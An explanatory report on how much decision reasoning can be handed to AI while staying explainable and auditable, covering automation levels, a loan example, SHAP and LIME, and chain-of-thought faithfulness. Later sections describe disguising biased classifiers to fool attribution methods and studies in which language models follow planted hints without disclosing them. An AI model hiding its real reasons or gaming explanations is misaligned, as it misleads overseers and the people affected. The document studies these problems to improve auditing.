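# How much reasoning can be delegated to AI while decisions stay explainable and auditable

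## The parts of a decision and what it means to hand them over

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many decisions that people used to make unaided. Banks use it to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to read scans, some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to flag claims for review. There are several kinds of AI. A predictive model learns from past cases to estimate a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, so it can summarise a file, compare options and draft a recommendation with supporting arguments. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions.

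People affected by a decision may want to know why it was made. Someone may want to check whether it was right, and if it was wrong, someone has to answer for it. When one person makes the decision, all of these demands fall on that person. Once an AI system does part of the work, the demands may have to be directed to different places, and there may be no one who can meet some of them. How serious that is depends a good deal on which part was handed over.

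### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

The usual way of dividing up a decision comes from research on how people work with machines such as aircraft and control systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. For example, a car's navigation system handles the first three stages when it collects traffic reports, predicts how long each road will take and picks a route. The driver handles the fourth by steering.

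Designers can automate each stage a little or a lot. To describe how much, the three researchers used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978 on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In shortened form it runs:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
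6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The wording of the levels fits the choosing and acting stages best, but a system can be at a different level for each stage. It might gather data with no human help and leave the choice entirely to a person. Human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it, changes most in the middle of the scale. Up to level 5, the system does not act until somebody agrees. At level 6 it acts unless somebody objects, so a person who is busy or asleep agrees by default. From level 7 upwards, nobody can stop an action beforehand, and the levels differ in how much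 people learn about it afterwards.

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Critics object that a single scale from manual to automatic cannot represent systems that do a great deal and still keep a person in control. The scale also omits the reasons for a choice, which matter for explanation, and covers only who chooses and who is told. Someone approving a suggestion at level 5 may see a full argument for it or only one word.

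### Handing over a sum and handing over a judgement

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for giving mental work to something outside the head. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes a task's demands so that the task takes less mental effort. An everyday example is setting a phone reminder for a dentist's appointment.

Someone who sets a reminder for an appointment gives up very little, because she still knows what the appointment is for and why she made it. Someone who adds up a household budget on a calculator has likewise chosen which figures belong in it and what the total is for, and can redo the sum if it looks odd. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students working on maths problems, contrasts calculators and spreadsheets, which left the reasoning to the student, with generative AI, which can do the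 reasoning as well. Risko, whom Pillay (2026) interviewed for *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, describes offloading as "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

Deciding whether a loan applicant is a good risk is a judgement, and it differs from a calculation in two ways. First, it takes far more time and effort to check, because nobody can rework it on paper and compare answers, and the outcome becomes clear only over years, if at all. Second, and more important for explanation, the way the considerations are weighed against each other is the reason for the decision. Someone who hands over the weighing therefore hands over the reasons too, and can get them back only if the system can supply them.

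*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes offloading a belief from offloading a phone number. Storing a number elsewhere moves information, while a belief commits the person who holds it, because she acts on it, draws conclusions from it and can be asked to defend it. If she took the belief from a chatbot, she is still answerable for it but may have little to say in its defence. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which a person adopts an AI's answer without forming her own judgement to compare with it. The paper distinguishes this from offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates a discrete task and keeps control of the rest.

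Most cases fall somewhere in between, and the subject matter doesn't determine where. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) imagine a student with a single maths problem. The student might let the AI submit the answer, review the AI's solution first, ask for an explanation along with the solution, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The problem is the same each time, but the student delegates very different amounts of the thinking. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) give a similar example from translation. A person can feed a whole novel to a machine translator and accept the output. Or she can work with it passage by passage, giving it the easy ones, keeping those she thinks it will get wrong and correcting what makes no sense. In the interactive case, they regard the tool as an extension of the translator's own thinking and think it plausible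 that she remains responsible for the result, though they worry that this may place too little responsibility on the developer.

*To Offload or Not to Offload* (Lindauer, 2026) raises the longer-term worry that people who stop thinking things through will lose the ability to explain their own opinions and actions.

### Explaining, checking and answering for a decision

Explaining a decision means giving the reasons that led to it. An AI system is explainable to the degree that a person can find out why it produced a particular output. Checking a decision means finding out whether it was correct and followed the rules. Being accountable for a decision means having a duty to justify it to others who can ask questions and impose consequences. People disagree about who should have that duty when an AI shaped the outcome.

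A person may be able to explain a decision, check it or be responsible for it without the other two. A retired banker who wrote a lender's rulebook can explain why a customer with only eighteen months in a job was refused a loan, but she can't check that figure without the file, and she no longer has to justify the decision to anyone. A statistician who receives ten thousand anonymous credit scores and the borrowers' later payments can check how well the scores predicted repayment without knowing how the lender produced them or being responsible for them. A government minister may have to answer to parliament for an official's refusal of a benefit claim, even though she hasn't heard the grounds for it and couldn't reassess them.

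Public demands tend to combine explanation with responsibility. In December 2026 Valentin Ionescu, president of Romania's Institute of Financial Studies, called for both the institution and a person inside it to be able to explain a credit or insurance decision influenced by AI, and to answer for it. According to Financiarul's *Valentin Ionescu cere ca un om să explice deciziile de credit*, the demand also covers cases where the program only flagged a risk to an employee who then reviewed the application. A bank could meet this demand in full and still have wrongly refused a customer. An explanation and a responsible employee give the customer a starting point for questioning the decision, but someone also has to check whether it was right.

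### A bank decides on a loan

Suppose a freelance designer asks her bank for a loan of 15,000 euros. Her income dropped last year because she took parental leave, and it has since recovered. What the loan officer can tell her depends on how much of the work the bank has given to AI.

At the lowest level, the AI only fetches bank statements, tax returns, and records of existing debts and repayment history. The officer reads them, notices the drop in income, asks about it and decides. She can tell the designer everything that counted in the decision and how much weight it had. Her one blind spot is a record the system failed to fetch, since she may not know it exists.

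Next, suppose the AI also analyses the records and scores the applicant. The designer gets 540, and the bank normally wants 600. The officer still makes the decision and can explain how she used the score, including whether she made any allowance for the parental leave. But she cannot explain why the score is 540. For example, she cannot tell whether the drop in income lowered it by sixty points or had no effect. If the refusal rests on the score, her explanation will leave out why the score was low.

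At the third level the AI recommends a refusal and the officer signs. Her signature looks the same on paper whether or not she has read the file. If she reads it before looking at the recommendation, she can give her own reasons, and they are the real reasons for her signature, even if the system reached the same result in a different way. If she hasn't read it because this is her fortieth recommendation of the afternoon, she can truthfully tell the designer only that the system advised against the loan and that she saw no cause to disagree. If the designer asks for more, she will probably open the file, find the drop in income and give that as the reason, though it may have had nothing to do with the recommendation.

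In the last case, the AI decides alone. When the designer calls, the officer can describe the bank's lending policy, read out any reasons the system generated, give the system's general track record if she knows it, and explain how to appeal. She knows nothing about why this application failed beyond what is on her screen.

Lending in practice mixes these levels. *Der Human in the Loop bei der automatisierten Kreditvergabe*, from the German internet institute HIIG, describes how an outside firm, typically a credit bureau, usually does the first assessment. The bank feeds that firm's score into its own traffic-light model, which calculates the risk of default. Clear cases get an immediate recommendation to accept or refuse, while risk analysts review the unclear ones and can depart from the model. The officer at the counter may therefore be two steps removed from the reasons for a decision,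 and one of those steps happens at another company.

Full automation was still rare in UK finance in 2024. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only about 2% were fully autonomous, according to the technology news site The Stack. These figures are two years old and cover all of finance, not just lending. Some lenders now plan to automate decisions fully. The Egyptian fintech company Klivvr, for example, expects to soon let AI agents approve loans without human sign-off, according to EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026).

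A bank can also move up a level without anyone choosing to. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes AI tools scoring corporate borrowers, rating their risk and comparing them with their peers before a banker calls them, often at banks that never added the tools to their credit policy. The credit committee still votes, but the AI analysis it receives may already have shaped the loan's price, collateral and conditions, even though the credit file is supposed to show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision.

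### Following the reasons or trusting the record

How much of the reasoning can people hand over while someone can still explain the decision, check it and answer for it? There are two broad answers.

One is that people must be able to follow the reasons. If the designer learns that last year's income counted against her, she can point to her parental leave, but without that reason she has nothing to contest. The officer needs the reasons too, because it is hard to spot an unusual case without seeing what a recommendation is based on. HIIG's researchers give nearly the same example, a sudden change of income through parental benefit, as something that algorithms miss and staff can correct. These benefits depend on the reasons being true and on people using them well. Human review also costs money. EnterpriseAM cites a World Bank Group finding that reviewing small loans by hand can use up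 much of what the lender earns on them, so requiring a person to follow every decision could leave some small borrowers with no offer.

The other answer is that proven reliability is enough. People rely on many things they don't understand, and a human officer's explanation of her own decision may be a story she put together afterwards. On this view, the bank should check how often the system is right and whether it does better than the officers did. Ahmed Abaza, who runs the lending-software firm Synapse Analytics, makes this kind of argument when he tells EnterpriseAM that his clients approve up to five times as many customers with 40% fewer bad loans.

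Those are a seller's figures, and even if they are exactly right, a count of bad loans covers only the people who got loans. The designer, once refused, never has the chance to show that she would have repaid, so her refusal cannot appear in the record as a mistake. According to EnterpriseAM, the groups most exposed to this are women, informal workers and young people, because a model can end up shutting them out where few of them are among a lender's past borrowers. A bank could check its refusals by lending to a random few of the applicants its model would refuse and seeing whether they repay, at some cost in bad debts. Without such a test, the bank has shown that its system is reliable about acceptances but knows much less about refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained.

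Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging automation first by how it affects the performance of the people working with it, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. A bank could set different requirements for different stages of a decision. It could accept a record-fetching system on its track record alone, since a missing tax return is easy to notice once the applicant sees the file, and still require that somebody be able to follow the reasons for rejecting an application.

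## Explanations computed from a predictive model

A loan officer who sees only that the freelance designer scored 540 cannot tell her whether last year's drop in income counted against her. A bank has three main ways to find out. It can use a model simple enough for people to read, compute how much each piece of information moved a complicated model's score, or look for a change to the application that would have turned the refusal into an approval. The last two are usually post hoc explanations, which means that a separate method produces them afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. It is therefore uncertain in each case how faithful they are, meaning how closely they match what actually caused the output.

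### Models simple enough to read

A points score adds up a few whole numbers. Criminologists have used such scores since at least 1928, when the Burgess model predicted parole violation by giving people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who reads that score can see what is wrong with it, which is a large part of the case for readable models.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a modern, five-item example that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. For instance, a person gains one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, but the result is short enough to fit on an index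 card.

A short decision tree uses a series of questions instead. A lender's tree might first check whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year and, if she did, whether her debts exceed 40% of her income. To explain a refusal, the officer reads out the answers that led to it. Rudin gives a real example from criminal justice, a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The algorithm that produced the list minimises the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

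Additive models are a little harder to read but much more flexible. They have one curve for each input, such as income or age, showing how much each value of that input adds to the score. The score is the sum of these amounts. A patient person can understand a whole model with ten curves, but probably nobody can understand one with several hundred.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it raised or lowered the output in one case. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results near the original. The weights in that formula are the explanation. SHAP is based on a method from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing winnings among players who earned them jointly. In SHAP, the players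 are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's output and a reference output, called the baseline.

If there are n features, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), with w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term in brackets is how much adding feature i to S changes the output. The weights make the sum an average of this change over every order in which the features could be added.

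In an invented example with two features, a bank's model gives a baseline loan applicant, who has modest debts and has never missed a payment, an approval probability of 0.60. High debt alone lowers it to 0.45, a missed payment alone lowers it to 0.50, and the two together lower it to 0.20. With two features, both weights are one half, so a feature's Shapley value is the average of its effect over the two possible orders of adding the features.

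| Order | Change from high debt | Change from missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 |
| Missed payment first | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
| Average | −0.225 | −0.175 |

Debt contributes −0.225 and the missed payment −0.175. Together they account for the whole fall of 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20. One of SHAP's attractions is that its values add up in this way. Twenty features produce more than a million sets to evaluate, so software often estimates the values from a sample of those sets.

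On its own, the debt would lower the applicant's probability by 0.15 and the missed payment would lower it by 0.10, for a total of 0.25. The other 0.15 arises only because she has both problems, and the Shapley formula splits it evenly between them. If the officer tells her that the missed payment lowered her probability by 0.175, she may expect it to rise by 0.175 once the missed payment drops off her record. It would actually rise by 0.25, from 0.20 to 0.45.

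### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation answers her question more directly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes counterfactuals as small hypothetical changes to the input that lead to a different output. For example, a bank might write, "If you had missed one fewer payment, you would have been approved." The paper, a meta-analysis, found only small gains from adding explanations to an AI's prediction.

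Whether that is true depends on the bank's approval cutoff. If the bank approves everyone at 0.45 or above, both that sentence and the same sentence about debt are true of the applicant in the example, and the bank has to choose which to send her. If the cutoff is 0.50, only the sentence about debt is true.

People can produce and use counterfactuals without understanding the model, but someone has to judge which changes count as small. There is no natural way to compare a thousand euros of debt with one missed payment, and a change that is easy for one applicant may be impossible for another. Rudin similarly objects that the minimal change may differ from person to person, and adds that a counterfactual does not help anyone combine the model's output with facts outside its database. The designer's parental leave is one such fact. A letter telling her that she needed 4,000 euros more income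 last year would be accurate but would not take the leave into account.

### How the same case gets different explanations

Every attribution compares the applicant with a baseline. Suppose the bank in the example changes its baseline to a typical applicant who also has high debt, and whose approval probability is therefore 0.45. Debt now contributes nothing, because both applicants have it, and the missed payment accounts for the entire fall of 0.25. The model, the application and the refusal have not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several common baselines, including a row of zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose that anyone who reports attributions should also state those assumptions.

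Correlated features raise a further problem, because it is unclear what it means to leave a feature out. For example, a model might use only debt, giving 0.60 to applicants with low debt and 0.40 to those with high debt. Half the applicants live in a postcode where everyone has high debt, and half in one where nobody does. For an applicant with high debt, SHAP has to divide the fall of 0.10 from the average of 0.50 between debt and postcode. One version of SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from randomly chosen applicants, and it assigns the whole −0.10 to debt. Another version draws values only from applicants who match her on the features already known. Because her postcode reveals her debt, this version assigns −0.05 to each feature, even though the model doesn't use postcodes.

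Random filling shows which features the model uses, but it tests the model on people who could not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Matching uses realistic people but can assign a contribution to a feature that the model ignores. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in credit data.

Rudin believes that this kind of confusion affected the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can depend on race even if the original does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible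 that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

Routine data preparation can matter as much as the baseline. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that grouped people's exact ages into bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP attribution changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME appeared steadier in most set-ups, but only because its explanations already varied so much between repeated runs on the same case that this variation hid the effect of the age bands.

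Given all these choices, different methods unsurprisingly disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. The researchers then compared six methods on standard datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has more features. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used a rule of thumb, such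 as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

In recent work on credit data, explanation methods agree more about which features matter than about their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. This difference would matter a great deal in a letter that gives an applicant the main reason for a refusal. *XALIGN* (2026) proposes relying on the findings that several methods share and marking the rest as uncertain. In its credit example, the methods agreed about the length and size of the loan but less about age. Two methods showed age lowering the output for several of the middle and older age groups, while a third showed an effect close to zero for those groups.

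This seems sensible, but methods with similar assumptions can agree and be wrong together. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. Such a model may well be easier to explain, but an outsider can no longer treat agreement as independent confirmation.

### Explanations that an owner can make look innocent

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest owner could hide a model's bias from standard explanations. They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, then disguised them so that LIME and SHAP would not reveal it. On the German loan data, the biased classifier used only gender. After the disguise, LIME ranked the size of the loan instalments relative to income as the most important feature in 91% of test cases. The disguise against LIME changed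 no test decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, and the classifier disguised against it reproduced only 80% of the original's decisions on the loan data. Even so, the disguise moved gender out of first place in 85% of cases.

These results are several years old and concern particular versions of two methods. Researchers have since worked on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one against this attack. But a defence against one way of disguising a model doesn't rule out others, and an owner may not need to disguise the model at all. A bank that can choose the method, the baseline and the age bands can try several combinations, each correctly calculated, and send out the explanation it likes best.

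### Rudin's case for doing without black boxes

To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if it is secret, as COMPAS is. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell whether her case is one of them.

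The argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. It is weaker against a Shapley value, which exactly answers a narrow question about one case, although people mistake it for an answer to a wider one. Rudin's practical points seem harder to answer. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS also does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, a judge could see the omission at once and allow for it. The list of three rules uses only age, sex and prior offences, yet it predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

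Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate than complex ones, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income, debt and payment history. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to readable models. Krishna and colleagues, for instance, say that researchers took up post hoc explanation because complex models are more accurate. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which won a prize, and according to Rudin the black boxes predicted no better. Rudin argues that we should expect this because a limited amount of data usually cannot identify one best model. Many different models therefore do almost equally well, and when there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

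Defenders of black boxes also argue that complicated models may find patterns that people would miss, and that secrecy may stop applicants from gaming the score. Rudin replies that a flexible readable model can often find the same patterns, and that a well-designed score should be hard to game because applicants would improve it by becoming better borrowers. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies earn less from a formula that anyone can copy.

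### What readability costs in accuracy now

Since Rudin wrote, tabular foundation models, such as the TabPFN series, have entered the competition. They are trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A bank then supplies its past loans along with the new application, and the model makes a prediction without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes these models as accurate but opaque. It finds some recognisable structure in their internal calculations, but most attempts to explain them still rely on post hoc feature importance.

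*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test for lending, compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. It measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and is also a black box, averaged 0.750. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that remains a standard reference in the industry, averaged 0.715 and scored lower than TabPFN-3 on all 14.

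So out of every hundred such pairs, TabPFN-3 puts about five more in the right order than logistic regression does. That is worth a lot of money to a large lender, and it matters to applicants because some of the misjudged borrowers would have repaid. The difference is also evidence against Rudin's claim, repeated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that the choice of model hardly matters.

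But logistic regression is one of the least flexible readable models, and Baesens and colleagues did not test a modern additive model. Their logistic regression was not always readable, because on the widest tables they first merged the original features into as many as 99 composite ones. However, logistic regression's average predicted default rate was almost exactly right, while TabPFN-3 underestimated defaults on every dataset, by 1.42 percentage points on average. The researchers note that banks can correct such a bias afterwards.

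The gap has been much smaller in tests of additive models against black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ways to detect heart disease from survey answers. A readable additive model scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The additive model also processed some 88,000 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched the black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly short of the best tree-based models on another.

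Other results are less encouraging. *TabTune* (2025), which introduces a software library for tabular foundation models, reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points ahead of boosted trees such as CatBoost. A readable model that only matches boosted trees would trail the foundation models by that much. There is also no single readable model that a bank can simply adopt. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, the kind a lender makes, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which method would perform best on it.

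Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018 and less well against those of 2026. Nobody seems to have compared a good additive model with TabPFN-3 on the same loans, which would settle the question for lending. Rudin has proposed a rule that would produce this evidence by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A bank would then have to show what its customers gain from a model that nobody can read, and a regulator could decide whether the gain is large enough.

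### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an outside auditor examines a bank's refusal of the applicant with high debt and a missed payment. If the bank uses a points score, the auditor can redo the decision by hand and see every input the score used and what it leaves out. She still can't conclude that the score is fair, because a permitted input can act as a proxy for a forbidden one. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that correlated variables make bias hard to detect even in a completely transparent model.

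If the bank supplies SHAP values for a black box, she also needs the model, the baseline, the version of SHAP and the prepared data, so that she can recompute the −0.225 for debt and confirm that the bank didn't make it up. She can also use the figure to decide what to check first. If the debt on file belongs to somebody else with the same name, she has a reason to reopen the case. But a value of zero for gender would not show that gender played no part, as the disguised classifiers demonstrate. Comparing the bank's actual decisions about similar men and women would be a better test. A large value for debt doesn't show that the refusal was correct either, because SHAP divides up wrong predictions in the same way as right ones.

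A counterfactual is the easiest of the three to check. The auditor removes one missed payment from the application, runs the model again and sees whether the answer changes. She can do the same for the freelance designer by restoring last year's income to its usual level. If the refusal becomes an approval, the drop in income caused the refusal. The test doesn't show whether people who have just come back from parental leave are worse at repaying. The auditor would need the bank's repayment records for that.

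## Explanations that language models give of their own reasoning

A bank that uses a language model can get an explanation from the model itself, without LIME or SHAP. If the model reads the freelance designer's file and recommends a refusal, it can also write several paragraphs about her income, her debts and the size of the loan. Any loan officer can follow these paragraphs, far more easily than a table of Shapley values. But Shapley values are calculated from the model's actual outputs, so an auditor can recalculate them. The paragraphs are more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the recommendation.

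### What the written steps do

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, the model runs one fixed round of calculation, called a forward pass, over all the text so far. A hard question may need more calculation than one forward pass allows. Writing out steps gives the model more passes, and each pass can use the results already written. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought for this purpose.

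The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested how well models answer multi-step questions without first writing out their reasoning. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

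A model that writes "Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon" (element 86) may have been unable to reach radon without writing out Tesla's age, or it may have already settled on radon and written the sentence to justify it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) calls the first role of written reasoning computation and the second rationalisation.

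Both kinds of text look the same, so researchers tell them apart by altering the reasoning. They cut it short and make the model answer at once, or insert a mistake and check whether it changes the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors in this way and finds that the role of the written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a related finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing long after they have committed to an answer.

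A loan recommendation could easily depend both on reasoning that the model has to write down and on reasoning that it doesn't. The model may need to write down the designer's debts to add them up, and then a wrong total would lead to a wrong recommendation. But reacting to her postcode or job title takes no arithmetic, so either could change the recommendation without appearing in the text.

### Which text the reader is looking at

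People use the word "reasoning" for several texts. One is the full chain of thought, which is everything the model wrote before it answered. Developers of commercial models often hide it and show a summary instead. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model may write that summary, and some products show only labels such as "planning" or "evaluating". In the designer's case, the full chain of thought might contain the sentence "The file does not explain the drop in income, so I will treat it as permanent." The summary "Assessed income stability" would be accurate, but the officer would not learn about the mistake from it.

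In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the full reasoning had let them see and correct the model's misreadings of a request, whereas with summaries they had to guess. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, said that the company was working on better summaries. Its writer could also imagine full reasoning becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models do more of their work in their reasoning steps.

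A model asked to justify its answer afterwards writes a new text. If the officer types "Why did you recommend refusing her?", the model bases its reply on the file, its earlier answer and whatever else is still in the conversation, which may not include the original chain of thought. It is in much the same position as the officer who signed without reading and opens the file only when the designer calls. Unlike the chain of thought, which came before the answer and could have affected it, the justification came too late to do so, although it may still happen to be right.

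### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

The standard test of faithfulness introduces an influence that the researcher knows about, then looks for it in the model's reasoning. It goes like this:

1. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B.
2. She asks the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, she adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
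3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the question is different.
4. She reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint as a reason. The share of changed answers that pass this check is the faithfulness rate.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used an early form of the test. The researchers suggested answers to the models, or arranged the worked examples so that the right option was always A. This shifted the models' answers, but their explanations gave other reasons. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer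 than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

Faithfulness scores have been higher in later tests, though the tests have changed too. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 changed answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do noticeably better. Models mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

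DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of a mention may explain the difference. The definition makes a large difference even on identical answers. A method that began with a keyword search counted 97.3% of the professor cases as faithful. A stricter method, which used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent work. The stricter test is the right one for an auditor, who wants to know why the model chose C.

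Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for hint-related words, which appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, as the professor example shows, but a gap this large suggests that someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of what she could have learned from the full reasoning.

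### Newer models and harder hints

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several versions of Gemini. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could often answer correctly without a hint, so that ignorance would not explain why it followed a hint. The simple hint was an answer planted in the data surrounding the question. For each model, they took the share of questions on which it followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer without a hint.

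The result ranged from 3 percentage points, for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. These models already have successors, but the result for a model as recent as GPT-5.5 shows that unfaithful reasoning is not limited to early systems. Following hints and failing to mention them were also separate behaviors. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle for failing to mention them. GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but failed to mention them most often.

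Dhoot and colleagues then made the hint harder to use. The planted text now encoded the answer as a sum such as X + D, with A counting as 0, B as 1 and so on. Here 23 + 3 makes 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, indicating option C. Most models could not reliably do such sums without writing them out, so a model that followed the hint would usually show its working. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell close to the no-hint level. For GPT-5.5 it dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder hints fairly often, but it almost always showed its working.

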